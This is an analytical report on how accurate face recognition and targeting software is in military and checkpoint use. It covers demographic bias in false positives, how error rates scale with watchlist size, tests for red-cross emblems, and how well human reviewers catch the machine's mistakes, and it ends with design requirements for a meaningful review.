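Old photographs also cause misses, especially photographs of teenagers. Grother reports that Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who were young teenagers in their stored photograph and ten years older in the new one. Armed groups recruit young people, so a watchlist may hold many such photographs. Grother also lists injury and very poor images among the remaining causes of error.

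### Which people the software confuses

Misses differ fairly little between groups of people, while false positives differ a great deal. Among the ten best algorithms in NIST's tests, the Federation of American Scientists reports, the average false-positive rate was:

- about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans
- about 4.6 times higher for women than for men
- about 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35.

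The differences can add up for one person. With the top algorithm of March 2025, roughly 1 in 50 comparisons between different West African women over 65 produced a false match, compared with about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The federation puts the ratio between the two rates at 358.

These comparisons used clear frontal portraits, so a better camera will not close the gap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives occur mainly because two faces are similar in shape, and that an algorithm may give a whole group higher scores if its training data included too few people from that group. Misses depend more on photography. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera fixed at the wrong height photographs a very tall person at an angle. A force can correct the lighting and camera height on site.

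NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), which used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, had already found more false positives among women, Africans, East Asians, the old and the very young. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced most of the algorithms and some have dealt with the problem.

NIST's more recent one-to-many tests show how much the choice of product matters. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people and set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.2% of Eastern European women who were not in the database. At that setting, one algorithm wrongly flagged around 40% of East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap came from the database, which held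 more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but a difference of about 60 times remains after allowing for that.

Estimates for narrow groups, such as women over 65 from one region, are less certain because they rest on fewer photographs. The test will also count a correct match as false if an official filed a visa photograph under the wrong name, and some countries may have more of these mistakes than others. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that his company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. He may be right about his customers, but a buyer can't check a figure given in a private conversation and should ask for results on the population it intends to scan.

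### Data, design and use

Training data explain part of the bias. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, an influential early collection, took its pictures from news stories, and 77.5% of them showed men. A network trained on few faces of one kind doesn't learn to tell them apart. Western algorithms have done better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian ones, and Grother notes that some Chinese products have low false-match rates for Chinese faces.

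Using equal numbers of faces from each group does not guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers built the BUPT-Balancedface collection with equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and white faces, but others later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures, which could affect the results.

Developers' design choices also affect how much false-positive rates differ between groups. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. Vendors often recommend a threshold after trials on their own photographs, which may include few people like those at a checkpoint in the Sahel. Developers can also train an algorithm to have similar false-positive rates across groups, but many have not. Since 2018, some leading developers have greatly reduced the differences between groups from one version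 to the next, while in other products the differences have grown. An upgrade therefore needs a new test, even if the vendor says it is more accurate.

The third cause is how people use the system. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, installed facial recognition mostly in non-white neighbourhoods and ran it with poor photographs and badly trained staff. The system produced thousands of false positives, and after one of them staff searched an 11-year-old girl. If an army scans only one ethnic group, everyone it wrongly flags will belong to that group, even if the software is equally accurate for every group.

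### The threshold and the 28 members of Congress

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Rekognition, a face recognition product that Amazon sold to police. The ACLU searched for all 535 members of Congress among 25,000 public arrest photographs, at a cost of $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. It left the threshold at Amazon's default, a "confidence" of 80%. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reported that Rekognition matched 28 members to arrest photographs of other people.

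Amazon blamed the 80% confidence threshold used in the test. A spokeswoman told Connecticut Public (2018) that 80% was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people. The company recommended 95% in a statement to Courthouse News, while the Federation of American Scientists says Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that Amazon's website showed 80% in an example of verifying users by their faces.

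Amazon was right that the threshold was far too low for matching people to criminals, but the ACLU was also right that a dangerous default is a fault in the product, since many users never change it. Militaries should therefore record who chose their system's threshold, when, and based on which test.

The word "confidence" is also misleading. It suggests that a match at 80% has an 80% chance of being right, yet all 28 matches were wrong. NIST warns that similarity scores can't be read as probabilities, but displaying a percentage next to a face encourages users to read them that way.

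The ACLU measured only false positives. Nobody it searched for was supposed to be in the database, so the test couldn't show how many real matches a threshold of 95% or 99% would have missed. A force that copied the test would still need to find out how often its system misses real matches.

People of colour made up 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches. The software falsely matched about 11 of the 107 members of colour (10%) and about 17 of the other 428 members (4%). Amazon pointed out that the arrest photographs might have included a disproportionate number of people of colour, which would have given those members more chances of a false match. The test can't separate that effect from bias in the software, and 28 errors are too few for a precise estimate.

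### From a rate per comparison to a number of people

A search makes many comparisons, so tiny error rates grow. Call the false-positive rate per comparison *f* and the number of people on the watchlist *N*. The chance that one comparison does *not* produce a false match is 1 − *f*. The chance that none of the *N* comparisons does is (1 − *f*)^*N*. An unlisted person's chance of at least one wrong flag is therefore:

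1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Multiplying *N* by *f* gives nearly the same answer when the result is small. In Grother's example, a casino compares its visitors with 500 known cheats, using a system that makes one false match per million comparisons. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, so if 10,000 visit each day, the casino will wrongly flag about five of them.

The formula can also be used to estimate the false match rate per comparison from the share of people wrongly matched. In the Congress test, the system wrongly matched about 5% of members to other people's arrest photographs, even though the 25,000 photographs searched imply a rate of only roughly one false match per 465,000 comparisons.

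Now take an invented military case. A force scans 50,000 people at checkpoints against a watchlist of 10,000. Of those 50,000, 100 are on the list, and the system finds 90 of them. The number of wrong flags depends on *f*:

| | *f* = 1 in 10 million | *f* = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong flag for each unlisted person | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| Listed people found | 90 | 90 |
| Unlisted people flagged | 50 | 499 |
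| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 15% |

(The 499 comes from rounding the chance to 1%. The full formula gives about 497.)

A vendor could truthfully say that the system in the right-hand column gives the correct answer for about 99% of the people it scans. But if guards act on its flags without further checks, more than five in six of the people they stop will have been wrongly flagged. These figures describe the system before any human review, so a commander can use them to work out how much work the reviewers will have and how many innocent people will depend on them to catch the error.

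The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, the proportion of people scanned who really are on the list. If only 10 of the 50,000 are listed, the better system finds nine of them and wrongly flags 50 others, so again only 15% of its flags are correct. A system that did well during a raid on a militia's base can therefore do badly at a busy market with the same settings.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags, but the system also misses more people on the list. Suppose the force with the worse system raises it until *f* falls to 1 in 10 million, and the system then finds 80 listed people instead of 90. It also flags 449 fewer innocent people. That trade-off is worthwhile if a flag can lead to detention or a shooting, but probably not if the list consists of abducted children.

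Searching long lists requires the most accurate software. If the software makes one false match per 10 million comparisons, a face search of the 13 million identities available to the US Army's new field kit would wrongly flag nearly three in four unlisted people. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of them, the software could make only one false match in about 13 billion comparisons. It is much easier to search a short watchlist first, or to combine the face with fingerprints or an iris scan.

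The formula assumes that the software compares the new face with every stored face separately, and that each comparison is an independent chance of error. Some algorithms instead adjust each score based on the others, or use an index to avoid most of the comparisons, so their rate of wrong flags may hardly rise as the list grows. NIST advises testing these algorithms directly. For any system, it is sensible to run the final test with a list as long as the real one.

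Grother shows that twins and siblings get unusually high scores when compared with each other. In a wanted man's home village, the people in front of the camera include his brothers and cousins, so an error rate measured on strangers will underestimate how many people the system wrongly flags. Someone who resembles a listed man may also be flagged every morning on the way to work, so 50 wrong flags may turn out to be ten people whom guards have stopped five times each.

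### How a tenfold difference between groups changes the result

The two columns in the table could describe the same software. Suppose its false-positive rate is 1 in 10 million for people from one region and 1 in 1 million for people from another. This tenfold gap is smaller than the average 23-fold gap between West Africans and Eastern Europeans. A force tests the system in the first region and finds that 64% of its flags are correct. When the force moves to the second region, using the same threshold and a local watchlist of the same length, only 15% are correct, and the number of wrong flags rises from 50 to 499.

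The guards' screens would look the same as before. Guards who had learned in the first region that most flags were right would now be stopping nine or ten times as many innocent people.

An average can hide the same problem within one region. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons between women and one per 10 million between men. If operators search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, the system wrongly flags about 180 of the women and eight of the men. The overall rate, about 9%, is roughly half the rate for women and more than ten times the rate for men.

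NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group, but the system will then miss more listed people in every group. Before doing this, a force should try to buy an algorithm whose false positive rates differ less between groups, which will not miss more matches if it is otherwise as good.

### Why military test data are scarce and go stale

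NIST can test so thoroughly because governments hold millions of passport and visa photographs with reliable names. The Federation of American Scientists says that no comparable collection exists for pictures taken in difficult conditions. The Federation also finds some evidence that differences between groups grow as the task gets harder. NIST says more cautiously that poor photographs may enlarge or shrink the differences in false positives, depending on the algorithm. Nobody can know which applies to a particular system until such pictures are collected.

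The shortage of suitable test data is worse for armed forces. Enemy fighters don't volunteer for tests, and when a drone films a man from two kilometres away, the operators often never learn who he was. A force can film its own troops from the same drone, but they wear different clothes from the enemy and usually come from a different population.

Scoring software is the hardest to test, because nobody has a complete and reliable register of who belongs to an armed group. If testers treat analysts' past judgements as the correct answers, they measure only how well the software agrees with the analysts, including when the analysts were wrong. The meaning of the error rates reported from Gaza therefore depends on who decided which answers were correct. Captured payrolls may provide better answers, but only about the people listed on them.

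The data that do exist can quickly become misleading. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* says that much battlefield data comes from the American wars after 2001 or from the front in Ukraine. It says Project Maven was designed to find car bombs, which have played little part in recent conflicts. Software that learned to associate men loading containers into a car with an attack may still do so in a town where people are fetching water. The article raises this as a possibility and does not claim that it has caused a strike.

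A test result should therefore have an expiry date, and it should expire sooner if the unit installs a new camera or makes the watchlist much longer. Between tests, the unit can check the system with little effort by comparing guards' decisions with the trial results. If 64% of flags were right in the trial and guards are now clearing four out of five flagged people, something has changed, and the unit should find out what before it acts on more flags.

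### Testing whether software recognises a red cross

The same calculation applies to object detection, except that there is no watchlist. Suppose a drone's software examines 20,000 vehicles, of which 40 are rocket launchers. If it finds 36 of the launchers and wrongly flags one in 500 of the other vehicles, it makes about 40 wrong flags, so more than half of the vehicles it flags are not launchers.

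Wrongly flagging aid workers is one of the worse errors. They often travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and stay in contact with armed groups to arrange safe passage. Software trained on military targets can mistake all of this for military activity. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are supposed to prevent attacks on those who display them, and deliberately attacking such people or vehicles is a war crime. But Just Security argues that the training data for military models appear to leave these emblems out or treat them as background. It also says that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers.

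The article proposes pass/fail tests that the software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before deployment, senior commanders would also have to confirm that the system had been validated for local aid organisations and civilian conditions. The Red Cross would help set standards and provide training data.

The proposal is practical, but a single pass or fail is too crude. A system might recognise a clean red cross on a white roof at noon but miss the same cross under dust, at an angle or in a thermal image, where paint may not show up. The test would need many pictures for each condition and a maximum number of misses, set in advance. Paired pictures would be especially useful. If the software makes the same recommendation for the same truck with and without the emblem, it isn't using the emblem, however well it did on other pictures.

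Many aid groups use their own logos, which the law doesn't protect as it does the three emblems, although their staff are still civilians. Testers would have to update the collection for each country. A vehicle with no visible emblem may still be an ambulance, so failing to detect an emblem can never count as evidence that a vehicle is a lawful target.

Some fighters have an incentive to paint red crosses on their trucks, though the law forbids it, and Just Security acknowledges the risk. But the software doesn't have to decide whether an emblem is genuine. It can withhold its recommendation and send the picture to a person, who can look for other signs and ask aid organisations whether they have a vehicle there. A false alarm delays the force and might let a target escape, but if the software misses a real emblem, the force could kill an ambulance crew.

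## How well human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

People are worse at comparing photographs of strangers than at recognising friends, though many assume they are equally good at both. In standard tests, they correctly judge whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar person only 70% to 80% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Reviewing flags is harder than these tests because the software has already searched thousands or millions of faces for the ones most like the person in the photograph.

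### Choosing among look-alikes

Australian passport staff use facial recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used the software to search photographs of more than a million passport holders for each applicant's face, then showed participants the eight closest faces. In half of the lists, they replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or answer that it wasn't there.

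The 24 passport officers who check such lists as one of many duties got 48% right, as did 48 untrained students and members of the public. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces for much of their working day, got 69%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% without identifying any fraudsters.

The time limit doesn't explain these results, because a separate group of students without one got only 45% right on adult faces. The officers had worked in the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and length of service had no relation to accuracy. Their individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had reported similar results when officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

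The look-alikes are probably the main reason the lists were so hard. In an earlier experiment, where people had assembled line-ups of ten faces from a small collection, participants made errors about 30% of the time. Part of the difference came from ageing, since an adult's two passport photographs were nearly ten years apart on average. But participants did just as badly on lists that didn't include the applicant, where ageing can't be the reason. White and colleagues conclude that the software makes the human's task harder by searching an enormous database. A larger watchlist produces more wrong flags, as expected from the arithmetic of one-to-many identification, and it probably also makes each one harder to reject.

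People usually do worse with faces from an ethnic group other than their own, but participants in this test did slightly better with non-white applicants (52%) than with white ones (48%). This result fits the explanation above. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had fewer close look-alikes to show for non-white applicants. With a watchlist drawn mostly from one population, reviewers would lose this advantage when checking members of that population.

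The examiners missed the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they scored higher because they were better at not picking the wrong person, the skill a reviewer of flags needs most. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a later run of the same test in which seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, got 76% right, compared with 46% for students. With such small groups, the difference between the super-recognisers and the examiners was not statistically reliable.

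### Seeing the answer first

Reviewers usually know what the software concluded before they look at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how this affects their judgement. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. About two-thirds of the volunteers also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", a judgement attributed to either a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels contained no useful information.

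| What the volunteers saw | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones about as well as before. Howard and colleagues measured this ability separately from how much resemblance a person requires before answering "same", and found that the labels changed only the resemblance required. Psychologists call the general effect anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first answer they receive. Labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a human, although volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications more.

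At a checkpoint, every flag arrives with the label "same", because the software sends only faces it has matched. Anchoring therefore always pushes reviewers towards accepting the flag, and telling them to resist may not help. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people followed the on-screen labels even when told to ignore them. The labels also have more influence when faces are harder to see. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found this with face masks, and a scarf pulled up against dust may well have the same effect.

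Showing reviewers a similarity score along with the software's answer seems to do less harm than showing the answer alone. Mueller and colleagues asked two groups of about 55 Londoners to judge 160 pairs, first alone and then with the software's output. One group saw only "match" or "mismatch". The other also saw a score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and was told what it meant. Both groups improved by about the same amount. But people who saw only the word leaned further towards answering "match", and became just as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones. People who saw the score adjusted their judgements less when it was close to the threshold. A score on an unfamiliar scale might not have helped them without an explanation.

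### Rare errors, short looks and long shifts

Only 10% of the pairs in Mueller's experiment showed different people, because impostors are rare at a real border. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only a tenth were. When mismatches are rare, people, including professionals, come to expect a match and need stronger evidence to decide otherwise.

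As software improves and wrong flags become rarer, a reviewer is likely to miss a larger share of those that remain. Conversely, if five flags in six are wrong, the reviewer may come to expect strangers and let a wanted man through. White and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in passport offices, where one estimate puts fraud at about one application in 400. Their test included the applicant in half of the lists, so it may have made the staff look more accurate than they are at work.

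Time pressure makes people rely on the software more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Americans saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answers on 18% of pairs after a two-second look and on 15% after ten seconds.

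Most of those changes were improvements, since the system was usually right. On the few pairs where it was wrong, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level after a two-second look and by 31% after ten seconds. The difference between the two viewing times could be chance, because the system made only two errors at each. The link with confidence was clearer, with participants switching to the system's wrong answer on 33% of pairs where they had only guessed and 7% where they had felt certain. A reviewer who hasn't had time to form his own view is more likely to accept a wrong answer.

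Towards the end of a shift, fatigue is also likely to make reviewers accept more of the false matches they are there to catch. Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which participants became considerably worse, over one long session, at recognising that two faces belonged to different people.

### When human and machine together do better

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that combining human and algorithm judgments can work. The researchers gave 20 very difficult pairs of face images to 184 people and four algorithms. Each person rated every pair on a seven-point scale from "strongly support same person" to "strongly support different people". The researchers then measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means that every same-person pair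 was rated more likely to show the same person than every different-person pair.

| Who judged | Number of people | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Staff trained in faster face comparison | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm (2017) | – | 0.96 |

Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores raised the median to 1.0, higher than the algorithm alone, the examiner alone or the average of two examiners. Averaging helps when the examiner and the algorithm make different mistakes, because a confident right answer from one can outweigh a hesitant wrong answer from the other. Averaging an examiner's ratings with those of a 2015 algorithm, which was only as accurate as a student, did not improve the results.

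Hua's participants also had help from a system that was more accurate than they were. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79% with its help, but the system alone scored 92%. They had accepted some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. In Mueller's experiment, the software made no errors and participants knew it was over 99.9% accurate in other tests, yet none of them matched its perfect score.

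The two sets of results differ for at least two reasons. Phillips tested experts, whereas Hua and Mueller tested members of the public. Phillips also collected the human and software judgements separately and combined them arithmetically, while the participants in Hua and Mueller saw the software's answer before deciding for themselves. These studies alone don't show which difference matters more. Howard's results suggest that independent judgement matters a good deal, since an examiner who has already seen "match" gives a judgement that partly repeats the software's.

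The examiners also worked in better conditions than any patrol will have, with three months, their own laboratory tools and roughly frontal pictures from a six-megapixel camera. They gave the highest confidence rating for a match to fewer than 1% of the pairs that showed different people. Even so, at least one examiner did worse than the median student, so testing individual reviewers is a better guide to their accuracy than their job title.

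### Simulated strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to decisions about the use of force. They showed participants eight greyscale aerial pictures in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. After hearing a robot's opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random.

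In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67%. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% overall to 54% in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. They were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they weren't changing their answers carelessly.

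The finding only partly fits the term "automation bias", though it is often cited as proof of it. Participants had to rely on a fading memory because they had no picture to re-examine that could settle the matter, and they were only about 50% confident in that memory when they deferred to the robot. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible to defer to an adviser you believe is more competent, even if that belief is false. The experiment does show that a human who can't check a recommendation adds very little protection against a bad one. Many reviewers can't check, including anyone who sees only a name and a score.

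*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

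How often people followed the AI depended on what they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience switched their answers to match the AI's in about 20% of cases. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. However, their main measure counts a switch to a right answer the same as a switch to a wrong one, so a higher rate isn't necessarily worse. The differences are also modest. A short course on AI could conceivably make reviewers with no prior knowledge more trusting.

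Participants switched their answers more often if they had done badly in practice rounds or were given harder pictures. The label "AI" had no consistent effect. People followed a well-tested human analyst more than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed the algorithm more when the adviser was still in training.

### From online volunteers to soldiers

Two studies from 2026 tested people with military training, and both found less deference to machines than studies of the public would suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public of similar age and education on a target-identification task. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to accept a mistaken recommendation. West Point's special academic theme for the 2024–25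 school year was humans and machines, which may have helped. But the academy also selects its students, so the comparison can't show how much the teaching contributed.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest trial with military participants, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (a tendency to reject a machine's advice), especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In a Carnegie Endowment article (2026) that appears to describe the same work, one of the researchers writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The researcher also complains that people repeat claims about automation bias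 in targeting without evidence.

This is a fair challenge to a common assumption, but reviewers who are averse to software don't necessarily catch its mistakes. Suppose only 50 of 100 proposed targets are genuine, and officers approve 70 of the strikes when a colleague recommends them but 60 when software does. The officers are averse to the software, yet they still approve at least ten attacks on the wrong people. A reviewer is useful if he rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and a general reluctance to approve doesn't guarantee that. The Israeli study also found that explanations from the software reduced the aversion, which helps when the recommendation is correct but is dangerous when it is wrong.

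Students and online volunteers can stand in quite well for ordinary guards or officers in studies of face comparison. The passport staff in White's study did no better than students despite years of practice. Volunteers are a bad guide to forensic examiners, who clearly outperform them, and a doubtful guide to how much a targeting officer will defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public is a reasonable proxy because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and nothing suggests that they would decide differently from the public, but the cadets' results are evidence against this.

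None of the participants in the laboratory studies was under fire. Fear, lack of sleep and pressure from a superior might make a reviewer defer more to the machine, while knowing that a real person will die might make him check more carefully. Horowitz and Kahn describe how Patriot air-defence units killed three people in two accidents in 2003 after automated tracking and identification went wrong. Established practice in those units had favoured the automatic settings. Two accidents are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that trained crews in combat can fail in the way one would expect from the laboratory studies.

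### The checkpoint after review

A force that knows how often its reviewers are wrong can work out how many people they will fail to protect. In the invented checkpoint example, both systems correctly flag 90 people, but the better one wrongly flags 50 others and the worse one 499. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones.

| | Better system | Worse system |
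|---|---|---|
| Right flags, before and after review | 90 → about 86 | 90 → about 86 |
| Wrong flags, before and after review | 50 → 20 | 499 → about 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% → 81% | 15% → 30% |

The same reviewer, working equally well, leaves the guards with mostly right flags in one case and mostly wrong ones in the other. The reason is that review multiplies the ratio of right to wrong flags by a fixed amount:

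ratio after review = ratio before review × (share of right flags kept ÷ share of wrong flags kept)

Here the reviewer keeps 95% of the right flags and 40% of the wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong flags improves by a factor of about 2.4, however accurate the software is. To bring the worse system up to 81%, he would have to reject 96% of its wrong flags while still rejecting only 5% of the right ones. Nothing in the face-matching experiments with ordinary staff or volunteers suggests that he would.

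Results from Howard's volunteers offer a rough check on the invented figures. When the label read "same person", the volunteers accepted 25% of the wrong pairs and 72% of the right ones as matches. At the checkpoint with the worse system, reviewers like them would leave about 125 innocent people flagged instead of 200, but would also release 25 of the 90 wanted people. About 34% of the remaining flags would be right. At the rates Howard measured without a label, about 95 innocent people would remain flagged, so the label would account for about 30 of the 125. The true figures would depend on the faces and the reviewers.

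Review can also increase the total number of errors when the system is already accurate. If the system produces 90 right flags and two wrong ones, a reviewer who rejects 60% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones will remove about one wrong flag and lose four or five right ones. If the flags lead to attacks, the force should still keep him, even though it will miss a few targets, because he may save an innocent person's life. If the system is used to find abducted children, he is doing harm, and the force should have someone follow up every flag he wants to reject.

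## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Even a careful review protects nobody if soldiers would have done the same thing whatever the reviewer concluded. They may have driven the flagged person away before the answer arrived, or the reviewer's screen may offer only an "approve" button. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that any system under human control must meet, and both lead to practical requirements for a review.

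### Tracking and tracing

The account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their view, a person controls an action if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons against it, and if the person has accepted that process as their own. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger collapse in the street, know he should help, and still fail to go outside. He lacks control because even a strong reason doesn't change what he does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this test to a whole military system, including the software, the interface and the people who use it.

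Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If an officer uses software to find out whether children are near a target, the software tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and not when they weren't. One correct report is not enough to meet the condition. In one experiment they cite, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

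Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects. They describe how a force can fail this condition. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system because they have had too little training. With facial recognition, the engineer who ran the field test may know that five flags in six are wrong, while the officer who answers for detentions has never seen the figure.

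When the system flags a man as a match, tracking requires that the force would have acted differently if he were not the person on the watchlist. Tracing requires that someone knew how the system goes wrong and knew that the decision was theirs to make.

The account sets no figure for how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and the rules of the activity determine whose reasons count. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the framework and tries to make it easier to apply. A system can also meet both of the account's conditions while it is being used to commit a crime. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the attack is under human control, which is why he is guilty of it.

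### A checklist for one flag

| The reviewer needs | Reason | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence he can inspect | He can't respond to facts he can't see | Ask for the screen as it looked at the time, with both images at full size, the other candidates and the reason for the listing |
| A source independent of the system | A second look at the same data tends to repeat the same error | Trace each item in the file to its origin |
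| Enough time | A hurried reviewer leans on the software | Divide the hours worked by the flags handled |
| Training | Someone has to know how the system fails | Ask him what share of flags is wrong at the current threshold |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | A refusal that others ignore changes nothing | Count past refusals and find out what followed |
| A default of no action | Otherwise a busy line counts as consent | Ask what happens when he answers "I can't tell" |

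Some agencies already insist on evidence they can inspect, because a court will ask for it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* quotes Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at that agency, which is the investigative arm of the US immigration agency ICE. He said that when his unit buys an AI tool, it checks whether staff can audit the outputs and open the source documents. A targeting cell rarely expects a judge to read its file, so its commander has to require evidence that can be inspected.

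It is hard to make a review independent of the system it checks. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's accuracy on a pair of faces rose and fell with the software's similarity score, so people and software are likely to fail on the same pairs. A reviewer who only compares the two photographs again may therefore approve the same look-alikes that the system wrongly matched. Scanning the person again is no better. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts a case documented by the news site 404 Media in which Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents use to match faces and fingerprints, misidentified one woman twice during a raid. Better sources are ones that could contradict the match, such as a fingerprint check on a separate system, or a neighbour who knows the person but doesn't know whom the soldiers want.

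A reviewer's authority to refuse an identification depends partly on the software. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human choices must actually affect the final result. In their medical example, a doctor who disputes a diagnosis must be able to change it, and the system must then use the changed version. Similarly, when a military reviewer rejects a name, it should disappear from every list, including the copy on the drone crew's screen.

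Superiors can also punish refusals without meaning to. If a commander asks every morning how many targets the cell lost but never how many wrong flags it caught, reviewers will soon learn to worry more about losing a target than about approving a wrong flag.

The default needs defining for each use. At a checkpoint, "no action" could mean letting the person stopped go or holding them for another hour, which is a detention. In a search for abducted children, by contrast, the default should be to follow up a doubtful flag.

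### Design choices that experiments support

The best-supported change is to make the reviewer record his own judgement before he sees the software's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) tested this with legal judgements based on testimonies. When the AI was wrong, people who judged first were more accurate than those who saw its assessment first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in the smaller of two experiments, but the larger one found no significant difference. Judging first therefore seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all, when the AI is right.

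*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think for themselves instead of immediately accepting an AI's advice. These features reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than explanations did, though they mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. People also tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, so reviewers may complain about the design that helps them most.

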